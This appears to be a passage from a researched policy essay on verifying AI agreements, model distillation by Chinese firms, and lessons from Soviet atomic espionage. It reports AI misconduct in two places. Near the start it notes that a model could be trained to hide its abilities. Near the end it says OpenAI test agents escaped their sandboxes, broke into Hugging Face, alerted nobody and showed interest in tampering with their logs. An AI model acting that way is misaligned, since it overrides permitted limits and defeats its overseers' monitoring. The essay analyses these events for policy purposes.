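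Proving an answer costs 70 to 95 times as much as producing it, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best such methods as thousands of times slower than running a model normally. Checking only a sample of answers would cut the cost further. If a rival could demand proofs for one answer in a million, chosen at random after the developer had given the answers, the proofs would add less than 0.01% to the developer's costs. A developer that had faked five million answers would have less than a 1% chance of going undetected.

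Such proofs would not show that the model was performing as well as it could. A developer could commit to a version that it had trained to hide its abilities, and every proof would still be valid. To detect this, a checker would probably need to examine or retrain the model, not just question it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to verify safety claims about loss of control. But deeper access also exposes more of the developer's secrets.

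Proving that a developer has no stronger model is harder still, because examining one model can't show that another doesn't exist. The checker would have to account for all the developer's large chip clusters and what each had been used for. Supervised access therefore still requires some of the inspections it was meant to replace.

A rival could also misuse supervised access to distil the model. Limiting the number of questions would help, since a test needs only a few thousand answers, far fewer than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used in its Qwen experiment.

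### Evaluators inside the companies

Another way to protect secrets is to have a third party do the monitoring. Coe and Vaynman say that, in principle, a monitor that reveals only whether a state has complied would avoid exposing any secrets to the other side. But both sides have to trust the monitor to be impartial and to keep out the other side's spies.

Amodei proposed something similar for AI companies in September, comparing it to bank supervision, in which regulators sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee. He called this the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable. Evaluators had usually had much less access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators often get limited access, limited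 information and little time. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

In October, Anthropic began giving this kind of access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six researchers get company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot block what they publish, but it can make them remove information in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data and model architecture. METR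 can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

The results so far show how much a company may still want to hide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text.

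The subject probably explains much of the difference. METR's October assessment looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and evidence on that is bound to include research that competitors would like to copy. Enforcing the speed limits that Amodei proposed in November on AI improving itself would require the same evidence, so companies will be most secretive about the activity that such a law would most need to check.

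A regulator could enforce the law without publishing the evidence, as bank supervisors do. But competitors would then have to take the regulator's word that everyone else was complying. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR does not deserve that trust. Gyges considers it understaffed and too close to Anthropic socially, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw the authority it has given METR. A law could prevent that withdrawal and probably fix the staffing. It would not persuade the Chinese government to trust an American non-profit, and Amodei lists verification among the difficulties of coordinating with authoritarian states.

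An evaluator that works with several companies is also a target for spies, who might learn about all of them by recruiting one person. Having evaluators work on each company's own laptops reduces the risk to documents and code, but evaluators could still pass on what they remember.

### Thieves outside the agreement

Even if two countries could check each other's compliance perfectly, a third could still steal a paused model from one of them. Suppose the members of an agreement have paused with the model from Levin's example, eight months short of superintelligence, and the slower developer is outside the agreement. That developer would need 40 months to reach superintelligence from a stolen copy, or 58 if it first had to build a similar model. The members could therefore pause for 50 months before an outsider with no stolen model would beat them to superintelligence, but for only 32 months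 after a theft.

An outsider with a fiftieth of the leader's compute would need more than 30 years at the same rate, so the members mainly have to worry about countries and companies with many chips. The members could invite them to join or try to limit their supply of chips. Neither step would stop a thief who only wanted to misuse the model. As a commenter told Habryka, extracting the recipe for a biological weapon takes very little compute, and afterwards the thief no longer needs the model.

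The least secure member largely determines how safe a pause is. Suppose two members hold equally dangerous models, and outsiders have a 5% chance each year of stealing one and a 30% chance of stealing the other. Over three years, there is a 71% chance that they steal at least one. Perfect security at the more secure member would lower this only to 66%, while bringing the less secure member up to the other's current standard would lower it to 26%. Members would therefore have good reason to help each other with security, even if they had previously stolen from each other.

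Checking one another's security would be awkward, though, because an inspector who finds a weakness also learns how to break in. A member could also cheat by letting a friendly country take its model and blaming thieves. The agreement could treat any leak as a breach, but that would punish members who had done their best to prevent one. Punishment also comes too late to undo the damage. Nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a model, whereas a country caught with too many missiles can destroy them in front of inspectors.

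### Which agreements can survive leaks

Agreements differ in how much inspectors need to see, and in how much one theft can spoil.

| Agreement | What the parties need to check | Effect of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of AI incidents | Very little | Slight, if reports leave out technical secrets |
| A limit on large data centres | Buildings, power use and chip supplies | Slight at first, but better methods weaken the limit as they spread |
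| Evaluators inside each company | Whether they have full access and can report freely | Serious if the evaluators themselves leak |
| A limit on training or automated AI research | What the chips are doing | Serious, because cheaters can start from stolen work and developers fear inspectors |
| A pause by developers that already have a dangerous model | That nobody uses, improves or loses the model | One theft can end it |

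An agreement to share incident reports can be useful even if one side doesn't fully comply, because neither side has to restrain itself in the expectation that the other will too. If China reported only half of its incidents to the United States over a hotline like the one the two governments have planned, the United States would still learn something and would have given up little.

A limit on data centres is easier to check than a limit on training, but it also restricts harmless uses. Coe and Vaynman give a similar example from between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Such a ban would have been easy to check but very expensive. A limit on data centres would also need regular tightening, because if algorithms keep improving at their past rate, the same chips will do eight times as much after two years. Theft helps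 spread the better algorithms to everyone, including countries outside the agreement.

A pause on dangerous models needs strong security against theft before it starts. Developers could manage with somewhat less security if they stopped before building such models, but governments may see less reason to agree while the danger still seems distant.

Political scientists who study arms control would add that checking is seldom the first obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be seriously open to a deal. Their willingness can change quickly. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* describes a 2026 book in which Vaynman finds that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible. Methods of checking take years to develop, so governments that wait for such a moment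 to start may have nothing ready. IFP, an American think tank, therefore recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to start preparing these methods now.

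## What atomic espionage did to the first attempts at arms control

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It proposed an international agreement to control them, unaware that Soviet spies had already taken the design. This is the closest historical case of a leader that could not keep its advance to itself, although only one side was stealing.

### What the spies took

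The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, produced two designs. One fired a piece of uranium into another. The more advanced one used explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction began. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Soviet Union received the plutonium design from two different spies and copied it for its first bomb. Less than 0.1% of the project's employees were spies, but they handed over about 10,000 pages, and one supplied plans of a uranium plant. The two most important spies were the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) describes another, Oscar Seborer, whom historians identified more than 70 years after he passed on information about the bomb's design.

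Soviet leaders were slow to trust their spies. The historian David Holloway recounts that a secret British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941 (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Nobody acted on it for about a year, partly because the German army was advancing on the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Later, Soviet leaders received the plutonium bomb design from two sources, which reassured them that the FBI had not planted it.

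The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Holloway estimates that spies saved it two or three years, since it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that they saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything, though he thinks they "surely saved much uncertainty". The forum study leans towards Holloway's view, since checking a design should be easier than inventing one, but considers his figure a subjective guess.

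### An offer from a country that felt secure

In March 1946 an American committee proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, wrote most of the report. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

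President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Baruch made the proposal tougher by adding punishments that no member of the UN Security Council could veto and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end, so it could walk away early, having learned a good deal and surrendered little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress. Under the plan, it would have to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

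The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, so that every country would destroy its bombs within three months and measures to check compliance would come afterwards. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned Baruch's plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

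Zaidi and Dafoe report that the American negotiators, Baruch and his advisers, preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. Scientists who disagreed could not easily argue with him because secrecy rules limited what they could discuss.

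| Who estimated | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, American science advisers, 1944 | Possibly within four years |
| Groves, from November 1945 | About 1965 |
| The first Soviet schedule | 1947 |
| Holloway, if there had been no spying | 1951 or 1952 |
| Actual test | August 1949 |

Even if better security had prevented all spying, Groves would have overestimated the American lead by about 13 years, because Soviet physicists were good enough to build a bomb themselves. The Americans were unwilling to compromise because they believed they had a long lead.

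This supports the claim that a leader confident of its lead will offer little. Bush and Conant, who expected a short monopoly, recommended sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. But people who expected to lose the lead did not always want to trade it away. In surveys from September 1945, about 90% of Americans thought the country could not keep the secret for long, yet about 70% did not want to share it.

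When news of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, it made Americans less willing to negotiate and sharply reduced support for international control of atomic energy, even among scientists. People seem to have taken the news as evidence that the Soviet Union was hostile, not that the American atomic monopoly would soon end. Historians disagree about how much the discovery changed American policy towards Moscow, which was already hardening over Eastern Europe and Iran.

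Better terms would probably not have won over Stalin. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counterproposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the programme. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Stalin would probably have wanted his own bomb even without the stolen design, but the design gave him another reason to refuse because it made him more confident of catching up without a deal.

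### The hydrogen bomb

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that American estimates of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb had ranged from two years to never, and that the news on 23 September 1949 of a Soviet test shocked almost everyone. The test started a faster arms race, but the window for a central atomic authority had in practice already closed, since the Department of Energy considers the Baruch Plan dead by early 1947. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* argues instead that the test closed that window.

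The next step was the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the atomic bomb. A committee of scientists under Oppenheimer advised against building it. Supporters answered that the Soviet Union had already beaten American forecasts once and might now be ahead. On 31 January 1950, Truman decided to develop it.

The Soviet Union was not yet racing to build a hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for one in 1948, and Soviet leaders had set up two groups to study the problem. In the summer of 1949 their physicists recommended building one, but Beria was busy with the first atomic test and did nothing. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Beria asked for draft orders only after Truman announced that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb, and Stalin signed them within weeks. The United States tested a hydrogen device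 in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less powerful one in August 1953 and a design comparable to the American one in November 1955. The American stockpile grew from about 1,000 bombs in 1953 to more than 20,000 by 1960.

Levin would expect the race to speed up once theft had narrowed the gap, and it did. But Habryka's concern about uncertainty also fits, because American officials feared a Soviet lead that did not exist. A well-placed spy could have told them, without stealing any designs, that Beria was ignoring the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union had much better information about its rival but was not reassured by it. It started research because of Fuchs's report and began building because of Truman's announcement.

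The end of the monopoly also made war more tempting to some people on both sides. Several American generals had wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it got the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think confidence in a long lead may have held others back, and that solid intelligence about Soviet progress could have triggered a war. Public support for a preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950. The United States, as the leader, had a reason to attack because the Soviet Union was catching up, whereas Katzke and Futerman worry that a follower will attack if it cannot steal.

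Having the bomb may have encouraged Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South. He had refused in 1948 for fear of American intervention, but agreed in 1950 partly because he thought Soviet atomic weapons would deter it. The Americans intervened anyway. The forum study concludes that without spying, the Korean War might have come later or not at all.

Hall thought he was preventing a war. He told the Soviet Union in 1944 that he did not want it to become "a power subjected to blackmail", and in the 1990s he suggested that an unbroken American monopoly might have led to an atomic attack on China. Nobody can test that claim, but the United States held a monopoly for four years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki and did not use the bomb again in that time.

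### How the superpowers came to accept limits

The first formal limits came in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and in 1972 the two superpowers agreed to limit their long-range missiles. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

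By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to attack by each other. Each could build its own hydrogen bombs and destroy the other's cities, and would have remained able to do so without further spying. Spying may have brought the first Soviet test forward by two or three years, but the two sides took another 14 years after that test to agree on a test ban and 23 to agree on limits on missiles. Theft can therefore explain only a small part of how they became vulnerable to each other, and it did not bring them quickly to an agreement.

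Other things had changed too. Stalin had died, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had shown how close the two sides could come to war. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, adds that seismic monitoring, air sampling and satellites let each side watch the other from a distance, which eased a long deadlock over inspections. Counting an opponent's weapons, as in Habryka's comparison, did not require having a copy of one.

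Equality seems to have helped as well. After the Cuban crisis, Soviet leaders decided to match American numbers because, according to Holloway, they thought the Americans would not otherwise treat them as equals. The limits on missiles came only after that build-up. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal strength in nuclear and conventional forces might have made a deal easier in the 1940s, because the two sides could have made matching concessions. This gives some support to the view that a narrow gap helps negotiations, but the Soviet Union closed the gap mostly by building tens of thousands of weapons.

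The 1972 agreements also limited defences against missiles, which helped keep each side vulnerable to retaliation. This is the nearest Cold War precedent for deliberately leaving oneself vulnerable, and it is more like Hendrycks and colleagues' plan to keep AI projects open to sabotage than like leaving models open to theft.

### Would less spying make AI safer?

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that AI espionage would probably make a catastrophe more likely. The author expects it to narrow the leader's lead, reveal rivals' progress and make rivals more hostile. Each of these raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a closer race can sometimes be safer, but the author thinks the extra hostility would outweigh this. People who care about safety might therefore want to stop spies even if they do not mind which project wins.

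The author also sees drawbacks in counterintelligence. Secrecy could make it harder to notice that an AI has the wrong goals, and background checks could send good researchers to less careful competitors. During the Cold War, the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

A commenter objected that a leader can risk slowing down only if it knows it is leading. If everyone keeps secrets and nobody can spy, the cautious assumption is that a rival is at least as far along, so the leader would put as little as it could into safety and might consider drastic action. The author replied that projects could keep their techniques secret but disclose roughly how capable they were. Someone then asked how to arrange "honest and credible disclosure", a problem that supervised access to models has yet to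 solve.

Atomic history supports the objection only in part. Before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, secrecy made American officials overconfident. The public made the opposite mistake, and by October 1947 about 60% believed the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity. After the test, officials also began to fear the worst, as the commenter would predict.

The commenter also doubted that spying creates much hostility, since governments spy on one another all the time. The author answered that an unsuspected spy in a sensitive post is different, and the reaction in 1946 supports this.

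Toby Ord, whose study of the bomb project is reviewed by Hatz, expects key ideas to leak and rivals to stay close behind even with security like that at Los Alamos. He therefore thinks it would be a mistake to put off AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because the leader would have very little time left to do it.

### Why a stolen model is different from a stolen design

The Soviet Union needed four years to turn a stolen design into a bomb. In 1951 its programme involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or searching for uranium, and problems had shut its first plutonium reactor for a year. Soviet scientists could not fully test their design until they had made the plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can run them as soon as they have enough chips and immediately check that the model works. After an AI theft, governments might therefore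 have days or weeks to negotiate before the thief could use the model.

A stolen bomb design is more like a developer's algorithmic insights, since both are of little use on their own. Leaked knowledge can also weaken controls on materials. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and the Soviet Union's poorer ore would have made a uranium bomb slower and more expensive to build. The stolen plutonium design gave it a way around the shortage. Stolen methods for training good models with less compute could weaken chip controls in the same way.

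The Soviet Union needed an atomic bomb to set off a hydrogen bomb, but its physicists still had to work out how to build the hydrogen bomb. A stolen AI model could do some of the later research itself. The theft in Levin's example could therefore matter more with time, whereas a single nuclear theft saved a few years and then mattered less and less.

An atomic test is also hard to hide. Washington learned of the Soviet test within a month, and both governments then knew the monopoly was over. A country could run a stolen model for years without a comparable sign. Its rival might keep bargaining as though still ahead, as Baruch did in 1946.

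## Whether distillation has led to cooperation so far

When the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, it did not know that Soviet spies already had the bomb's design. American AI developers know that Chinese companies copy their models, and have said so publicly since at least February 2026. If a leader becomes more willing to negotiate once it learns that it cannot keep its advances to itself, there should be some sign of this by now. The copying has clearly led American developers to cooperate with each other to stop it. The American and Chinese governments have also started to cooperate on AI safety, but probably for other reasons.

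### Rivals with a common thief

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information about attempts to distil their models. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg called the collaboration rare.

Sharing lists of suspicious accounts helps because copiers spread their requests over several companies and resellers, so one company may see too few of them to recognise a campaign. Companies also give up little by sharing, since the lists do not show competitors how to train a better model and nobody has to slow down. Companies that share such lists might still refuse to limit what they build.

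By September the three were also cooperating on safety. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said its safety partnerships with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been active for several weeks. The companies were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

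Growing fears about AI seem to explain the companies' safety partnerships better than copying does. Going by Lehane's "several weeks", the partnerships began in about August, months after the companies started sharing information on copying and soon after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) also connects the plan with these fears and with pressure to make AI safer. The shared problem of copying may still have helped, because people who had spent months exchanging information about distillation would probably find it easier to discuss safety.

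Copying has also divided American companies, because many of them benefit from cheap Chinese models. In July Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. Nvidia later launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 40 members promise to share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. According to Platformer, the alliance grew out of frustration that the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked could not defend itself with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models and had to use Chinese ones. Developers of closed models face a common threat from copying, but some of their customers and suppliers would rather have more open models, wherever they come from.

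### How Washington responded

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies detect distillation better, compare their findings with those of other developers, cloud companies and resellers, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training.

The third recommendation could make a future agreement harder to check. Supervised access to a rival's model is useful only if the model performs at full strength. Chinese testers would know that the American government had advised companies to give worse answers to users they suspected of copying. Companies could exempt official testers, but the testers would need a way to confirm the exemption.

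The government has also threatened punishment. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts that on 21 July Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". He said officials were finding watermarks, or identifying traces, of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform for copying Anthropic's Fable without detection.

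Fedasiuk describes two camps in Washington. One wants to restrict or ban Chinese models in American infrastructure, partly because of the copying. The other includes many software engineers who rely on those models and deny that anything improper has happened. Fedasiuk supports sanctions for large-scale fraud but would leave distillation itself legal, since every AI developer uses it. He expects that stopping the distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

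The government's stated reason for some of the strictest limits on American models was misuse, not copying. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the administration invoked export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after hearing that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards on hacking. It also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could show that its safeguards were strong enough. Such limits also make distillation harder.

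These responses are closer to Aschenbrenner's advice than to what Habryka or Jordan might have hoped for. In the payoff example, a leader facing a 90% chance of theft did slightly better by paying for security than by signing an agreement. The United States has likewise tried to make copying harder and more costly and has not offered China terms for limiting development.

Threats of sanctions can still lead to a deal about theft itself. In 2015, after the United States threatened sanctions over Chinese hacking, Xi Jinping and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. A similar promise on distillation is conceivable, especially as the American agencies think the Chinese government probably knows about the campaigns. But it would protect the American lead without limiting what either side builds. Supporters of mutual vulnerability want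 a deal that limits development, which the leader would accept because it could not protect its lead.

So far China has responded to threats with threats of its own. After Bessent's warning, China's commerce ministry said it would take "all necessary measures", according to The Next Web. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned in September of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

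### The agreements of September and November

Neither government seemed interested in slowing AI down when Xi visited Washington in late September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that a deal on AI safety could win Trump and Xi the Nobel Peace Prize. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) describes the response to this idea. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the American debate would only hamper sound governance of AI.

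The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

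Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it doesn't specify what the guardrails are. Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition.

Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement also resembles one from November 2024, before the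 dispute over distillation became public, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent saw no conflict between this and the military agreement, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". He also said American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which people were using in cyberattacks.

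### What brought the two governments to talk

Accusations of copying and steps towards cooperation happened close together in 2026, so their order alone does not show what caused what.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic report attempts to distil their models |
| May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |
| 17 July | Xi calls for international cooperation on AI |
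| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked another company, and Bessent threatens sanctions over copying |
| 30 August | A Chinese state-media account sets conditions for AI talks |
| 8 September | Three American agencies publish their advisory on distillation |
| 25–26 September | The two governments announce the AI dialogue and incident channel |
| 16 November | The United States tightens its chip restrictions |
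| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

Officials have mostly mentioned copying as a grievance. Bessent, the lead American official for the AI talks, used it to justify sanctions, and Xinhua's announcement of the dialogue doesn't mention copying. This is weak evidence about their motives, because a government that was negotiating out of inability to protect its own companies would be unlikely to admit it.

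The terms of the agreements are more informative, because none of them limits AI development. A leader that had given up on keeping its advances might seek such a limit, since winning would be worth less to it. The dialogue and the incident channel impose no limits at all, and the military agreement restricts only how the two sides use AI. The United States also tightened its chip controls in November, which makes sense only if it still hopes to preserve a lead.

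Trade best explains why the leaders met so often. By November they had met three times that year and were planning a fourth meeting for December. They agreed on mechanisms for trade and investment, lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each side, an extension of their trade truce to January 2027, and better communication about AI risks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who thought both sides might want to build trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade. Setting up an incident channel is similarly easy compared with resolving a dispute over chips.

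AI was on the agenda for reasons other than trade, and one was likely the attack that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents by asking them to exploit flaws in real software, and that some of the tasks were impossible. The agents found ways out of their isolated test environments, left each other notes, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None alerted a human, and at least a fifth showed interest in tampering with the records of their actions.

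An incident channel is an obvious response to an attack like this, which could just as easily have hit a Chinese company. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports in Chinese and English. The newspaper of China's science ministry covered the attack prominently and in neutral, technical language.

Even so, the attack cannot be the whole explanation. Four days before OpenAI disclosed it, Xi said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and promised to work with developing countries through a new international organisation, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Chinese officials were asking about the agenda for AI talks with the United States in July, so planning may have started before the attack. ChinaTalk also had the impression that Beijing understood the threat but did not yet consider it urgent. Much of the Chinese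 coverage celebrated Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which seems to have helped it investigate the attack afterwards more than stop it.

Chinese officials worried more specifically that someone would use Anthropic's Mythos against China. They asked why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). If fear of Mythos made China keener to talk, then a model China couldn't copy helped negotiations more than the models it was able to copy. That result would follow from both Anthropic's argument for a long lead and the payoff example, in which the follower gains most from signing when it cannot get a copy.

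But that fear has not made China offer concessions. China wanted access to the model, and it wanted American companies to follow the same rules as everyone else. The United States did not offer to slow down either. A leader that still thought it could win would be unlikely to make that offer.

Distillation may have contributed to the talks indirectly. If it helped Chinese developers build more capable models, it also gave Washington more reason to worry about accidents and attacks involving those models. A channel for reporting incidents would be of little use to the United States if only American models were dangerous. This is probably the best argument that distillation led to some of the cooperation, but Bessent concluded from the danger of Chinese models that the United States should stay ahead of them.

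None of this shows how the United States would behave if theft were fast and complete. Distillation gives a rival only part of a model's abilities, usually months late. In the payoff example, the leader preferred an agreement only when the follower had more than a two-thirds chance of catching up. American officials do not seem to think the chance is anywhere near that high.

### Whether the accusations made talks harder

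China's commerce ministry rejected the claim of industrial-scale distillation and accused the United States of politicising the issue, according to *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026). ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that people in China saw Anthropic's first accusations, in February, as hypocritical politics. The accusations added to resentment over Anthropic's decision in September 2025 to refuse service to Chinese-owned companies.

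By late August this resentment was affecting preparations for the talks. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel of the state broadcaster CCTV that often signals official thinking, said that no substantive discussion could begin until the United States proved that its AI companies faced the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. It also wanted the two countries to decide together what counts as a real safety threat and what is only competition. It complained that the United States had treated Chinese models as a threat because they were cheaper and more open.

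Accusations of distillation are easy to dismiss in this way because the accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Fudan University has published an analysis of the commercial interests behind Anthropic's policy proposals. If Chinese officials see warnings about AI safety as another attempt to hold back cheaper rivals, they will be less inclined to believe sincere ones.

The distrust extends to engineers. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips. Liu expected AI to match him at this within a year and did not welcome it. But he reasoned that other companies would end his career even if he stopped, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He thought Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be about as bad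 as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Online comments were overwhelmingly supportive.

Liu speaks only for himself, and DeepSeek has not endorsed his post. But his reasoning bears on the claim that a long American lead would make China more willing to negotiate. The prospect of Anthropic staying ahead forever made him want to build competing models and give them away. A government might respond to the same prospect by negotiating, but it would find plenty of engineers who preferred to race. Any agreement would also need engineers, because each country's experts would have to examine the other's monitoring devices.

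Accusations of copying are only part of the reason for this hostility. Zhang puts more weight on Chinese technologists' discovery that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. A few months earlier, Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, had found that Western writing on AI safety was surprisingly well received in Chinese technology media. His example is an influential Chinese account that earnestly summarised an essay by Amodei in January and called him "gentle and elegant". That was before Anthropic's first accusations of distillation, but also before its *2028* paper and Amodei's September essay, which both asked the US government to hold China back. The effect of the accusations is therefore hard to separate from the effects of those two publications.

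The accusations did not stop the talks. The two governments announced their dialogue less than three weeks after the American agencies published the advisory. The Shenzhen meeting also went ahead despite the new chip restrictions and a spying scandal that had led Huang to resign from Nvidia. Bessent said the leaders did not discuss the scandal. The accusations have probably made it harder for the two sides to agree on what AI safety means, and that will matter more if they try to negotiate limits.

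### Theft in simulated AI races

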